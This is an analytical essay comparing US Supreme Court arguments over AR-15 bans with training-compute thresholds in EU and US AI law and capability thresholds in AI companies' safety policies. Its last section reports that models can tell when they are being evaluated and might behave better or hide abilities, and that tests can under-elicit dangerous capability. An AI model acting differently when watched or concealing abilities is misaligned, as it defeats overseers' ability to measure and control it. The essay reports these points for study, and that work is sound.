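The Supreme Court passed up an earlier chance to settle the question in June 2025, when it refused to hear the challenge to Maryland's ban, by then called *Snope v. Brown*. Thomas dissented. Kavanaugh, now a justice, agreed with the refusal so that more lower courts could rule first, but wrote that the owners had a "strong argument" that AR-15s are in common use. He added that the Court "should and presumably will address the AR-15 issue soon" (quoted in Gun Talk, 2026). Neither the refusal nor his statement is binding precedent. The Court took up the present cases a year later.

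The challengers say the common-use test decides both cases. Sauer and colleagues trace the test to 1181, when Henry II required Englishmen to keep lances and iron helmets, the usual arms of the day. Parliament later updated the list to include swords and then a type of long gun. In 1792 Congress told militiamen to supply themselves with a good musket or rifle. But those laws required people to own certain weapons, which does not by itself show that a legislature could never ban them.

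Their most useful suggestion is that judges assess common use by looking at legislation instead of sales figures. If Congress and a large majority of states have long banned a class of weapon, that is strong evidence that it is not in common use. If it has long been legal in most places, it probably is in common use. They count 40 states where AR-15s are legal and ten that ban them, but their footnote cites statutes from eleven states. Bragg (2026), in *Supreme Court asks*, also gives eleven, citing the Giffords Law Center, a gun violence prevention group.

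A judge can count statutes quickly, without hearing from a survey expert. But this version openly adopts what Breyer objected to in *Heller*, since what Connecticut may ban would depend on what other states have banned. It also measures the wrong thing if the point is to respect people's choices, because a weapon could be legal in every state and still have hardly any buyers.

Sauer and colleagues drop counting for new weapons because they accept that a right shouldn't depend on whether a state bans a gun soon after it goes on sale. Judges would instead ask whether the new weapon is more like those governments have traditionally banned or those they have traditionally allowed.

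### Common use under questioning

Chief Justice John Roberts raised the same problem at the argument. He asked Peter Patterson, the gun owners' lawyer, whether Connecticut could have banned the rifles in 1990, before they became so popular. Patterson said no, because a weapon "does not have to earn the status" of common use. "Well, then 'common use' doesn't seem to make much sense," Roberts replied, according to Balls & Strikes' *The Conservative Justices Think Lawmakers Should Be Powerless to Stop School Shootings* (2026), a commentary that strongly favours the bans.

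If Patterson had said yes, the right would have depended on how quickly a legislature acted. But if a rifle is protected before anyone owns it, something other than its popularity must be protecting it, and he needed to say what. He suggested that "common" might refer to the common people and what they consider acceptable. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson asked whether he was surveying them, and pointed out that courts ordinarily assume legislation reflects what the people want.

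Justice Neil Gorsuch had a different solution. He called common use "a difficult test" and suggested asking whether a weapon suits both self-defence and militia service. A semi-automatic rifle, he said, "meets that standard the day it is put on the market" (Henderson, 2026, *AR-15 Bans*). This is close to a capability test, and it avoids the problem that a weapon cannot be in common use on its first day on sale. But judges would have to decide how suitable a weapon must be, a judgement the common-use test was supposed to leave to buyers. They would also need to explain why an M16, which suits militia service very well, does not suit self-defence.

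Justice Elena Kagan told Solicitor General D. John Sauer, who argues for the federal government, that she found it "inconceivable" that no state could ban a technology "because of its super dangerous qualities". Sauer answered that the people, not the government, should decide what is too dangerous. Kagan then posed a hypothetical in which some people want hand-grenade launchers but the people of Connecticut don't. Sauer said the launchers would have to be "in common use for lawful purposes" to be protected.

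His reply excludes grenade launchers today, but only because few people own them. It doesn't explain why a state should have to accept them if buyers elsewhere made them common. Sauer could rely on the written brief, which treats long-standing bans as evidence that a weapon is not in common use. For a dangerous weapon that nobody had yet banned, he could rely only on the comparison with older weapons.

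### Separating the rifle from the handgun

Elizabeth Prelogar, a former Solicitor General, defended both bans. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, she asked the justices to let legislatures ban a weapon whose "technical capabilities" make it "an outlier compared to other arms", however popular it is. For the AR-15, she cited its range and "wounding capacity", both greater than a semi-automatic handgun's.

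Justice Amy Coney Barrett was not sure that AR-15s could be distinguished from handguns. She told Prelogar that the reasons for calling AR-15s dangerous and unusual "would seemingly translate right over to semiautomatic handguns", which *Heller* protects. Kavanaugh remarked that "all guns are dangerous", and Justice Samuel Alito called the relative deadliness of the two a "hotly disputed empirical issue".

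Comparing the guns' capabilities shows why Barrett is worried. A semi-automatic pistol also fires as fast as its owner can pull the trigger, and many pistols take large detachable magazines. The AR-15 has more range and wounding power than a pistol, but a bolt-action deer rifle can shoot as far and hit harder, and neither law targets deer rifles. The AR-15 does fire faster than a deer rifle, but so does the pistol.

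Prelogar's strongest argument is therefore that the AR-15 combines a rifle's power with a pistol's rate of fire. A legislature could define that combination in law, for example as a minimum bullet energy at 100 yards and a minimum number of shots in ten seconds. Such a law would also cover some semi-automatic hunting rifles, including the Ruger Mini-14, which Congress exempted by name in 1994. Voters who own hunting rifles might object, but the limit would at least be based on what makes the guns dangerous.

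Neither Connecticut nor Cook County wrote a law like that. Prelogar used an argument about capabilities to defend lists of names and features, but changing a rifle's grip doesn't change how far it shoots. Another weakness is that whether a gun is an outlier depends on what else is on the market. If manufacturers sold enough other guns with the same power and speed, the AR-15 would no longer be an outlier, but it would be just as dangerous.

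The two sides also use "dangerous" to mean different things, so neither can rebut the other with its own figures. Prelogar meant what the rifle can do in one attack. The challengers and the federal government meant how often criminals use each kind of gun, and by that measure handguns are far worse.

| Figure | What it measures | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| At least 16 million people | Americans who own an AR-15, about one in 20 | Sauer and colleagues |
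| At least 28 million guns | AR-style rifles in the United States, an estimate by the gun industry's trade association | Sauer and colleagues |
| 60–65 per cent | Survey respondents who called self-defence a major reason for owning an AR-style rifle | Sauer and colleagues |
| 38 per cent and 3 per cent | Homicides of every kind in 2025 committed with handguns (5,179) and with rifles of any type (363) | Sauer and colleagues |
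| 53 per cent and 3 per cent | Gun murders and non-negligent manslaughters in 2024 involving handguns and rifles of any type | Bragg |
| About 30 per cent | Fatal public mass shootings from 1966 to 2023 in which an assault weapon was present | Bragg |

Sixteen million owners is 80 times the number of stun gun owners that Alito considered enough in *Caetano*. If that is the standard, AR-15s are plainly common. Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted that fewer than a third of Americans own any gun, and asked how often anyone has used an AR-15 in self-defence, a number she thought "infinitesimally small". Patterson answered with the reasons owners give for keeping the rifle. Very few handgun owners ever fire at an attacker, so her measure can't distinguish the two guns without a matching count for handguns. In *Heller*, Scalia relied on which gun people choose to protect their homes, not on how often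 they fire it.

The homicide figures are strong evidence that AR-15s account for a small part of ordinary gun crime. Even if all 363 recorded rifle killings had been committed with AR-style rifles, that would be about one killing a year for every 77,000 such rifles. The true number could be lower, because the 363 include killings with other types of rifle, or higher, because police often don't record what type of gun a killer used. Those gaps in the records probably explain most of the 44 per cent of gun murders in 2024 that fall under neither handguns nor rifles.

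Connecticut tightened its law because legislators were worried about rare attacks with many victims, which barely affect these annual totals. Prelogar told the justices that AR-15-style rifles are used in the "overwhelming majority of mass shootings". But the study Bragg cites found assault weapons in only about 30 per cent of fatal public mass shootings. Prelogar may have had a narrower group in mind, such as the deadliest recent attacks, but the claim is too strong for mass shootings in general.

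Sauer and colleagues also write, citing Judge Richardson's dissent, that some studies have found that victims are more likely to die in handgun shootings than in rifle shootings. If that is right, it weakens Prelogar's argument from wounding capacity, though the risk to each victim is different from the number of victims one gunman can shoot. To apply a test of unusual danger, a court would have to choose between these measures, and *Bruen* discourages judges from making that kind of choice.

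### What legislatures could still do

Barrett was as doubtful about the other side. She told Patterson that his position left legislatures "without a lot of options" for dealing with mass shootings, which he agreed were a social problem. Patterson named several measures that might be allowed:

- "red flag" laws, which let a court take guns from someone it considers dangerous, if they include fair procedures
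- limits on carrying weapons
- restrictions on violent felons
- gun-free zones such as schools

Barrett also suggested that a government that could not ban a popular weapon might still "maybe regulate the heck out of" it, for instance through heavy taxes. Congress did much the same in 1934 with a $200 transfer tax that hardly anyone paid. A right to own a rifle would mean little if a state could tax rifles that heavily, so a ruling that forbids bans but permits heavy regulation would leave courts to decide when a regulation amounts to a ban. Sauer and colleagues accept that governments may regulate some classes of weapon more strictly because criminals are especially likely to misuse them.

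If the justices rule for the gun owners, the scope of the ruling will matter. Kris Brown, who leads the gun-control group Brady, told Bragg that they could protect only AR-15s, because so many people own them, and leave other restrictions in place. They could instead set a stricter general standard that limits on magazine capacity might not meet. Koper and colleagues considered those limits the more important part of the 1994 law.

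Both bans remain in force while the justices consider the cases, and a decision is due by the summer of 2027.

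## Training-compute thresholds in European and American AI law

Elizabeth Prelogar defended lists of rifles by pointing to what the rifles can do. Legislators wrote capability directly into the European Union's AI Act of 2024. But developers may not know a model's full capabilities until people use it, so the legislators chose training compute as a stand-in.

The Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models "with systemic risk". (A provider is a company or other body that develops a model and offers it on the EU market.) These providers must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it creates, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. On 24 August 2026, its AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions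 for those in the systemic-risk group, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### A capability test with a number attached

The main rule, the European Commission's *Article 51*, places a model in the systemic-risk group if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Providers and regulators must presume that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations.

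The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission confirms that this level will rise as models improve. A company that releases a model in 2028 with the abilities of today's best could therefore argue that the model is not among the most advanced, although it would be just as dangerous as today's best are now. Prelogar's "outlier" argument about the AR-15 has the same weakness.

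The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the training compute before the main training run starts, so it can learn about a model months before anyone can test it.

When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe. The Commission reasons that a model with good safeguards still has risks that someone must keep managing, and that the classification determines who is responsible for managing them.

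The Commission can also correct the opposite error by designating a model that falls below the threshold. The provider's new duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision, which largely avoids the problem Schauer saw in extending a rule to unlisted cases. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

Both corrections apply only to general-purpose models, which the Commission also identifies partly by compute. Its rough guide is 10^23 training operations and an ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. It then looks at what the model does, so a system that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations. This exempts many harmless products, but it probably also exempts a specialised biology model that can only design dangerous proteins, however capable it is.

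### Wide use as a reason to regulate

The Commission decides whether to designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, its training data and compute, its benchmark results, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

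American gun owners argue that a legislature may not ban a weapon because it is widely used, but under Annex XIII wide use is a reason to regulate. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) explain why in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research service. A chatbot with a slight political bias does little harm in one conversation, but it could shift public opinion if millions of people consult it, even if it isn't especially capable. They concede that wide use alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they think the milder harms are almost certainly happening already.

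It is less clear that the Commission could designate a model for its popularity alone. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which seems to exclude a popular model without such capabilities. Röttger and colleagues think reach can count, citing Recital 111 of the Act's preamble, which treats a large market impact through reach as an alternative to high capability. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties, so a provider could reasonably contest such a designation.

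### California, New York and Congress

President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order in January 2025, but state legislators kept its threshold of 10^26 operations.

California set a training-compute threshold in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model has some duties, such as publishing a report when it releases the model. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

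In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a different second condition. The bill covered models whose training exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered smaller models trained on the outputs of a qualifying larger model, a process called distillation, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold.

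Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a September 2025 bill that would require federal testing of the models it covers.

California's law is simpler than the EU's because a developer can't argue that its model is an exception, and no official can add a model below the threshold. Companies can more easily predict whether the law covers them, but if it covers a model it shouldn't or misses one it should, only the legislature can fix the error, by changing the definition.

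### Calculating a model's training compute

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. The Commission therefore accepts this approximation for many large language models:

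training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The company has to notify the Commission, but the model is not a frontier model in California. A model with the same number of parameters would cross the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion training tokens and the American one after about 42 trillion. The Commission allows an error of 30 per cent either way, which does not change the result here but could for a model just below a threshold.

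The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so a calculation based on the total would overstate their compute.

A company can check its estimate by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would take about 12 weeks to train the model in the example.

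The Commission also has to decide which computation to count. If a company uses a model to generate 100 private training texts and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It does not have to count safety tests, failed experiments that were useful only for what its staff learned, or the training of a larger model that it uses for distillation.

### Why legislators chose compute

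A regulator can know a model's planned training compute, a single number, before training begins. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note that even imperfect proxies are often easier to administer than direct measures of ability, and more predictable for the companies they cover. A developer can tell from its compute budget whether the EU rules will apply. By contrast, it took a Supreme Court ruling to settle whether Michael Cargill's bump stocks were machine guns under federal law.

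*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that compute also leaves physical traces, since large training runs need a lot of electricity and specialised chips, and that cloud companies already record their customers' chip use for billing. But those records don't cover a company's own data centres or show what a customer did with another cloud provider. According to Ansari, neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent way to verify the figures companies report.

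A company can easily estimate its training compute, but the estimate may be hard for an outsider to check. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law may fail through widespread non-compliance if companies alone decide whether it covers them, and they cite earlier AI policy in New York as an example. A regulator with access to the company's records could catch most false reports, because 20 million hours of chip time are hard to hide from an auditor.

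A developer that reports nothing is harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how inspectors might enforce an international agreement on AI, reports that satellites reliably detect computing sites above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The training run in the example is therefore roughly at the limit of satellite detection. As dangerous abilities come to need less compute, inspectors will have to look for smaller sites among a much larger number of ordinary buildings.

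### Larger training runs and better methods

Ansari notes that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, which is a tenfold increase about every 20 months. A fixed threshold that once covered only a few leading models will therefore soon cover many ordinary ones. Experts he cites recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If better methods cut the requirement by 90 per cent, a model that once needed 2 × 10^26 operations to train would need only 2 × 10^25. California's law would no longer cover it, though it would be just as capable. To keep covering such models, legislators would have to lower the threshold.

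A single training-compute threshold can't both track the most advanced models and control a particular danger. If the aim is to track the most advanced models, as the EU's definition implies, the threshold should rise as their training runs grow. If the aim is to control a particular danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as models need less training compute to provide that help.

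The Commission can change the EU threshold or add benchmarks to it without a new Act, but it has no fixed formula or timetable for doing so. The threshold was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text. California's Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### Distillation

When one company distills another's model, the Commission counts the operations used to generate the training text but not those used to train the larger model. Suppose another company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of them generated by the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Generating the trillion tokens takes another 0.8 × 10^24, at two operations per parameter for each token. The total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the EU threshold,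 because it excludes the 3.6 × 10^25 operations that trained the larger model.

The small model will usually be weaker than the large one, so adding all of the large model's training compute to the small model's total would be excessive. But the small model may keep much of the particular ability that worries regulators, especially if its developer chose the trillion tokens to teach that ability. The hardware is also easier to hide, since about 700 H100 chips could do the work in 12 weeks.

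The Commission can respond by designating the small model. It might also treat a company's own distilled version as part of the original, since it regards everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model. This would not cover a version distilled by a rival. New York's original bill covered both cases directly, because its test was based on whether the larger model was a frontier model and how much the distillation cost.

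### Computation after training

Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when someone uses it. Users can often get better results by letting a model reason for longer, or by asking it many times and keeping the best answer. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers once may take only 10^24 in one that does more computation per question. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the tradeoff will vary by task. But he is right that neither the European threshold nor the revoked American order counts this computation.

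The method works best when a computer can check the answers. Someone looking for a way to break into a program could have the 400-billion-parameter model make 10,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, and test each one by running it. This would take about 8 × 10^19 operations, roughly two-millionths of what the training took, and would not appear in even a perfect record of every training run.

Brundage and colleagues also criticize early rules for focusing on pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. This objection is weaker against the current laws, because the EU and California both count reinforcement learning. The objection about use is harder to answer, because adding the compute spent on using a model to its training total would make the number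 depend on its customers. A popular homework assistant might then pass the threshold while a rarely used hacking tool did not.

Regulators could instead test a trained model with the extra attempts and tools that a determined user would give it. Such a test would measure ability directly, as the capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies are supposed to do.

### Choosing what to measure

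Bommasani and colleagues compared four kinds of threshold. The table gives their main points.

| What the threshold measures | Example | When the developer knows the result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Usually before training | Misses small companies with powerful models |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Before training | Says little about how people will use the model |
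| The model's abilities | Score on a test of finding software flaws | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Developers of open models may not know who uses them |

They recommend starting with the purpose of the rule. A state that wants to protect start-ups should look at company size, while one that wants to prevent cyberattacks should look at what models can do in tests. They think compute should not be used alone and may work best as an easy first filter to find models that deserve a closer look.

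The EU uses training compute as a first filter, but a provider can contest the result and the Commission can add models that the filter missed. The weakness of this approach is that both corrections depend on evidence of a model's ability, which was hard to measure in the first place. California also uses compute to decide which models are covered, and then adds a criterion about the company.

### Regulating the developer

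A government could go further and make the company the main thing it regulates. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine a developer's safety and security practices as a whole, including its computers, management and the models it uses only internally. A model can cause harm before its release, for instance if somebody steals it, and a test of the released product would come too late to prevent that. An audit of the whole company would also cover a developer that builds several smaller models, each below the compute threshold, and combines them in one product.

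The law would still have to define which companies it covers. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of size such as staff numbers. The Chinese company DeepSeek has shown that a small developer can build an influential model, while a huge manufacturer or bank may only be experimenting with AI. California's SB 53 avoids covering large companies of that kind by requiring both a frontier model and high revenue. A bank with billions in revenue has no duties under the law unless it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations.

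A new laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, spend most of it on training and still have no revenue. Under SB 53 it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A threshold based on spending on AI research and computing would cover the laboratory from its first large training run. It would also be harder to avoid through distillation, as long as the company's other spending kept it above the threshold. But it would miss a small firm that cheaply distils a dangerous ability from someone else's model, so a government worried about such firms would still need a way to test their models.

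## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

The largest AI companies already test their own models for dangerous abilities and have published rules on what they will do if they find any. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists three such policies: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In each, the company describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and promises stronger security and tighter control over release once a model has them.

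### What a model would have to be able to do

The table gives the lowest threshold each company sets for three dangers. Anthropic's wording comes from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. The other two columns paraphrase the frameworks that OpenAI published in April 2025 and Google DeepMind in September 2025.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
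|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
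| Automated AI research | Could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles largely because of automation | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Has sped up AI development well beyond its historical rate |

The biological thresholds specify whom the model would be helping, because advice that is useless to a professor of virology might make a student dangerous. OpenAI also measures help against the tools available in 2021 and counts only what goes beyond them. Without a fixed date, a company could argue that its model's dangerous help adds nothing because rival models already give the same help.

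Anthropic's second biological threshold covers weapons nobody has made before that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. For this threshold, Anthropic compares the model with the best models of 2023.

A model that reaches one of these thresholds can still go on sale, so the effect is closer to the licensing of gun kits than to a ban. At its first biological threshold, Anthropic applies a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include classifiers, separate AI programs that block dangerous conversations; exemptions for trusted users; rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards; and security against theft of the model. At the second threshold, Anthropic extends these safeguards to more kinds of request. OpenAI requires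 adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the level in the table, "High", and during development at the next level, "Critical". Google DeepMind tightens security and reviews the case for its safeguards before a general release.

Anthropic has no cyberattack threshold, which is surprising because the US government chose cyber ability as the thing to test in its executive order of June 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August risk report, Mowshowitz calls it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threats. He understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks the company has to deal with the risk in practice.

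### From fixed levels to written arguments

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. It promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped naming the tests in advance and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that a predefined test may miss a new danger or be much stricter than the danger justifies. It also dropped two numerical requirements, to use 1 per cent of compute for elicitation and to keep a sixfold safety buffer, because research kept making such specific methods out of date. In Kaplow's terms, Anthropic moved from a rule towards a standard. Its staff can use the best test available, but outsiders can no longer look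 up what result would count as crossing a threshold.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models advanced enough to meet its threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic clearly has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and its own precautions are weaker.

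OpenAI made a similar allowance in 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, a few months before Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Companies with similar technology can evidently disagree about which abilities should have a threshold.

### Claude Opus 4

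In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model with ASL-3 protections. The company could no longer rule out that it could help someone build a weapon, but had not established that the model could do so.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed the company to release a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had passed one and had the ASL-3 safeguards. A model that was neither sufficiently far away nor known to have passed a threshold had to be treated as if it had passed. Uncertainty therefore counted against releasing a model without those safeguards, as it had counted against the gun's owners in *Miller*.

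Anthropic's most direct test gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The system card, the document of test results that Anthropic publishes with a model, reports average scores of 25 per cent for the first group's plans and 63 per cent for the second's, each plus or minus 13 points. The second average is about two and a half times the first. With Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, the average was 42 per cent, and Anthropic left that model under its older protections.

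The experiment matches the threshold's wording well, because it measures how much the model helps a person rather than how much it knows. But no participant handled a pathogen, and a plan that scores 90 per cent is useless if the missing 10 per cent is the step that makes the weapon work. There is also no accepted way to estimate how many more attacks a score two and a half times higher would lead to. Anthropic had to decide at what point between 42 and 63 per cent its doubts became serious enough.

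Anthropic was sensible to err towards protection, because the first sign of too little protection might have been an attack. If the protection was unnecessary, some biologists had harmless questions blocked.

A capability threshold protects people only if somebody keeps testing the safeguards after it triggers them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its past assessment of this risk, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

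### Twice the rate of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is about the speed of an entire company's work, so no single test of a model can show whether it has been met. The company meets it if its models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times the cost, or if AI doubles the rate of progress.

Doubling here means fitting two ordinary years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, developers in an ordinary year use three times as much compute as the year before and get three times as much out of each operation, so effective compute grows ninefold. A company moving at double speed would therefore increase it 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold.

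Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further. In July 2026 the company specified that the threshold would not be met if AI doubled the pace but other problems halved it, leaving overall progress level.

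From August to October 2026, a small team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models, computing and staff. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

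The main figure comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

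Taken at face value, these figures fall a little short of Anthropic's threshold. If the earlier pace is 1, the current pace is 1.9, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, then the pace without AI would be about 1.18. The actual pace is only 1.6 times that. At the top of the interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives just over 2. The calculation is rough because the 80 per cent is a guess, but the answer depends on choices that the policy's wording does not settle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. She read the assessment and the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

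### The August report and the November decision

METR also reviewed the public version of Anthropic's August risk report, which said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the report's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

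METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The criticism is therefore about how Anthropic reported a close call. A reader of the public version would have thought the models were comfortably below the threshold, when Anthropic's own staff thought they might have crossed it.

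On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling.

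Zinner thinks there is a good reason to count expectations. By the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind the tested models is finished, so a company that waits for the scores will act late. Breyer had the same worry about legislators who wait to see how people use a new weapon. But outsiders can check a score more easily than a forecast, and they could not check this one at all. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and forecasts for future models were among the evidence it kept METR from publishing.

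Meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The company says it will pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats from employees or AI systems. It also plans to check its models systematically for dangerous behaviour. If a risk report covering such a model omits important information, at least one outside reviewer must receive the full version, with only rare deletions for legal reasons.

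### Why a score can mislead

A model can score low because testers failed to elicit its full ability. In 2024 Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten has about a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. If testers allow one attempt and criminals make ten, the test understates the danger, and the company has a commercial reason not to investigate the difference thoroughly. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low, and began tracking such gaps.

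Models can also tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 conversations into tests and real-world use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing. A model that knows it is in a test might behave better than usual or hide an ability. The study does not show that models do this, but Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

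Other tests become useless because models get too good at them. When one model scores 96 per cent and its successor 98, the test can no longer show whether the second is slightly better or much better. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had passed its research threshold, and said that doing so required judgements "more subjective than we would like". By August, models had reached the ceiling of its best task-based research tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that research abilities are getting harder to measure in publicly available models too.

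Anthropic partly filled the gap by asking its staff how much the models helped them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that relied on this survey and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and noted that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

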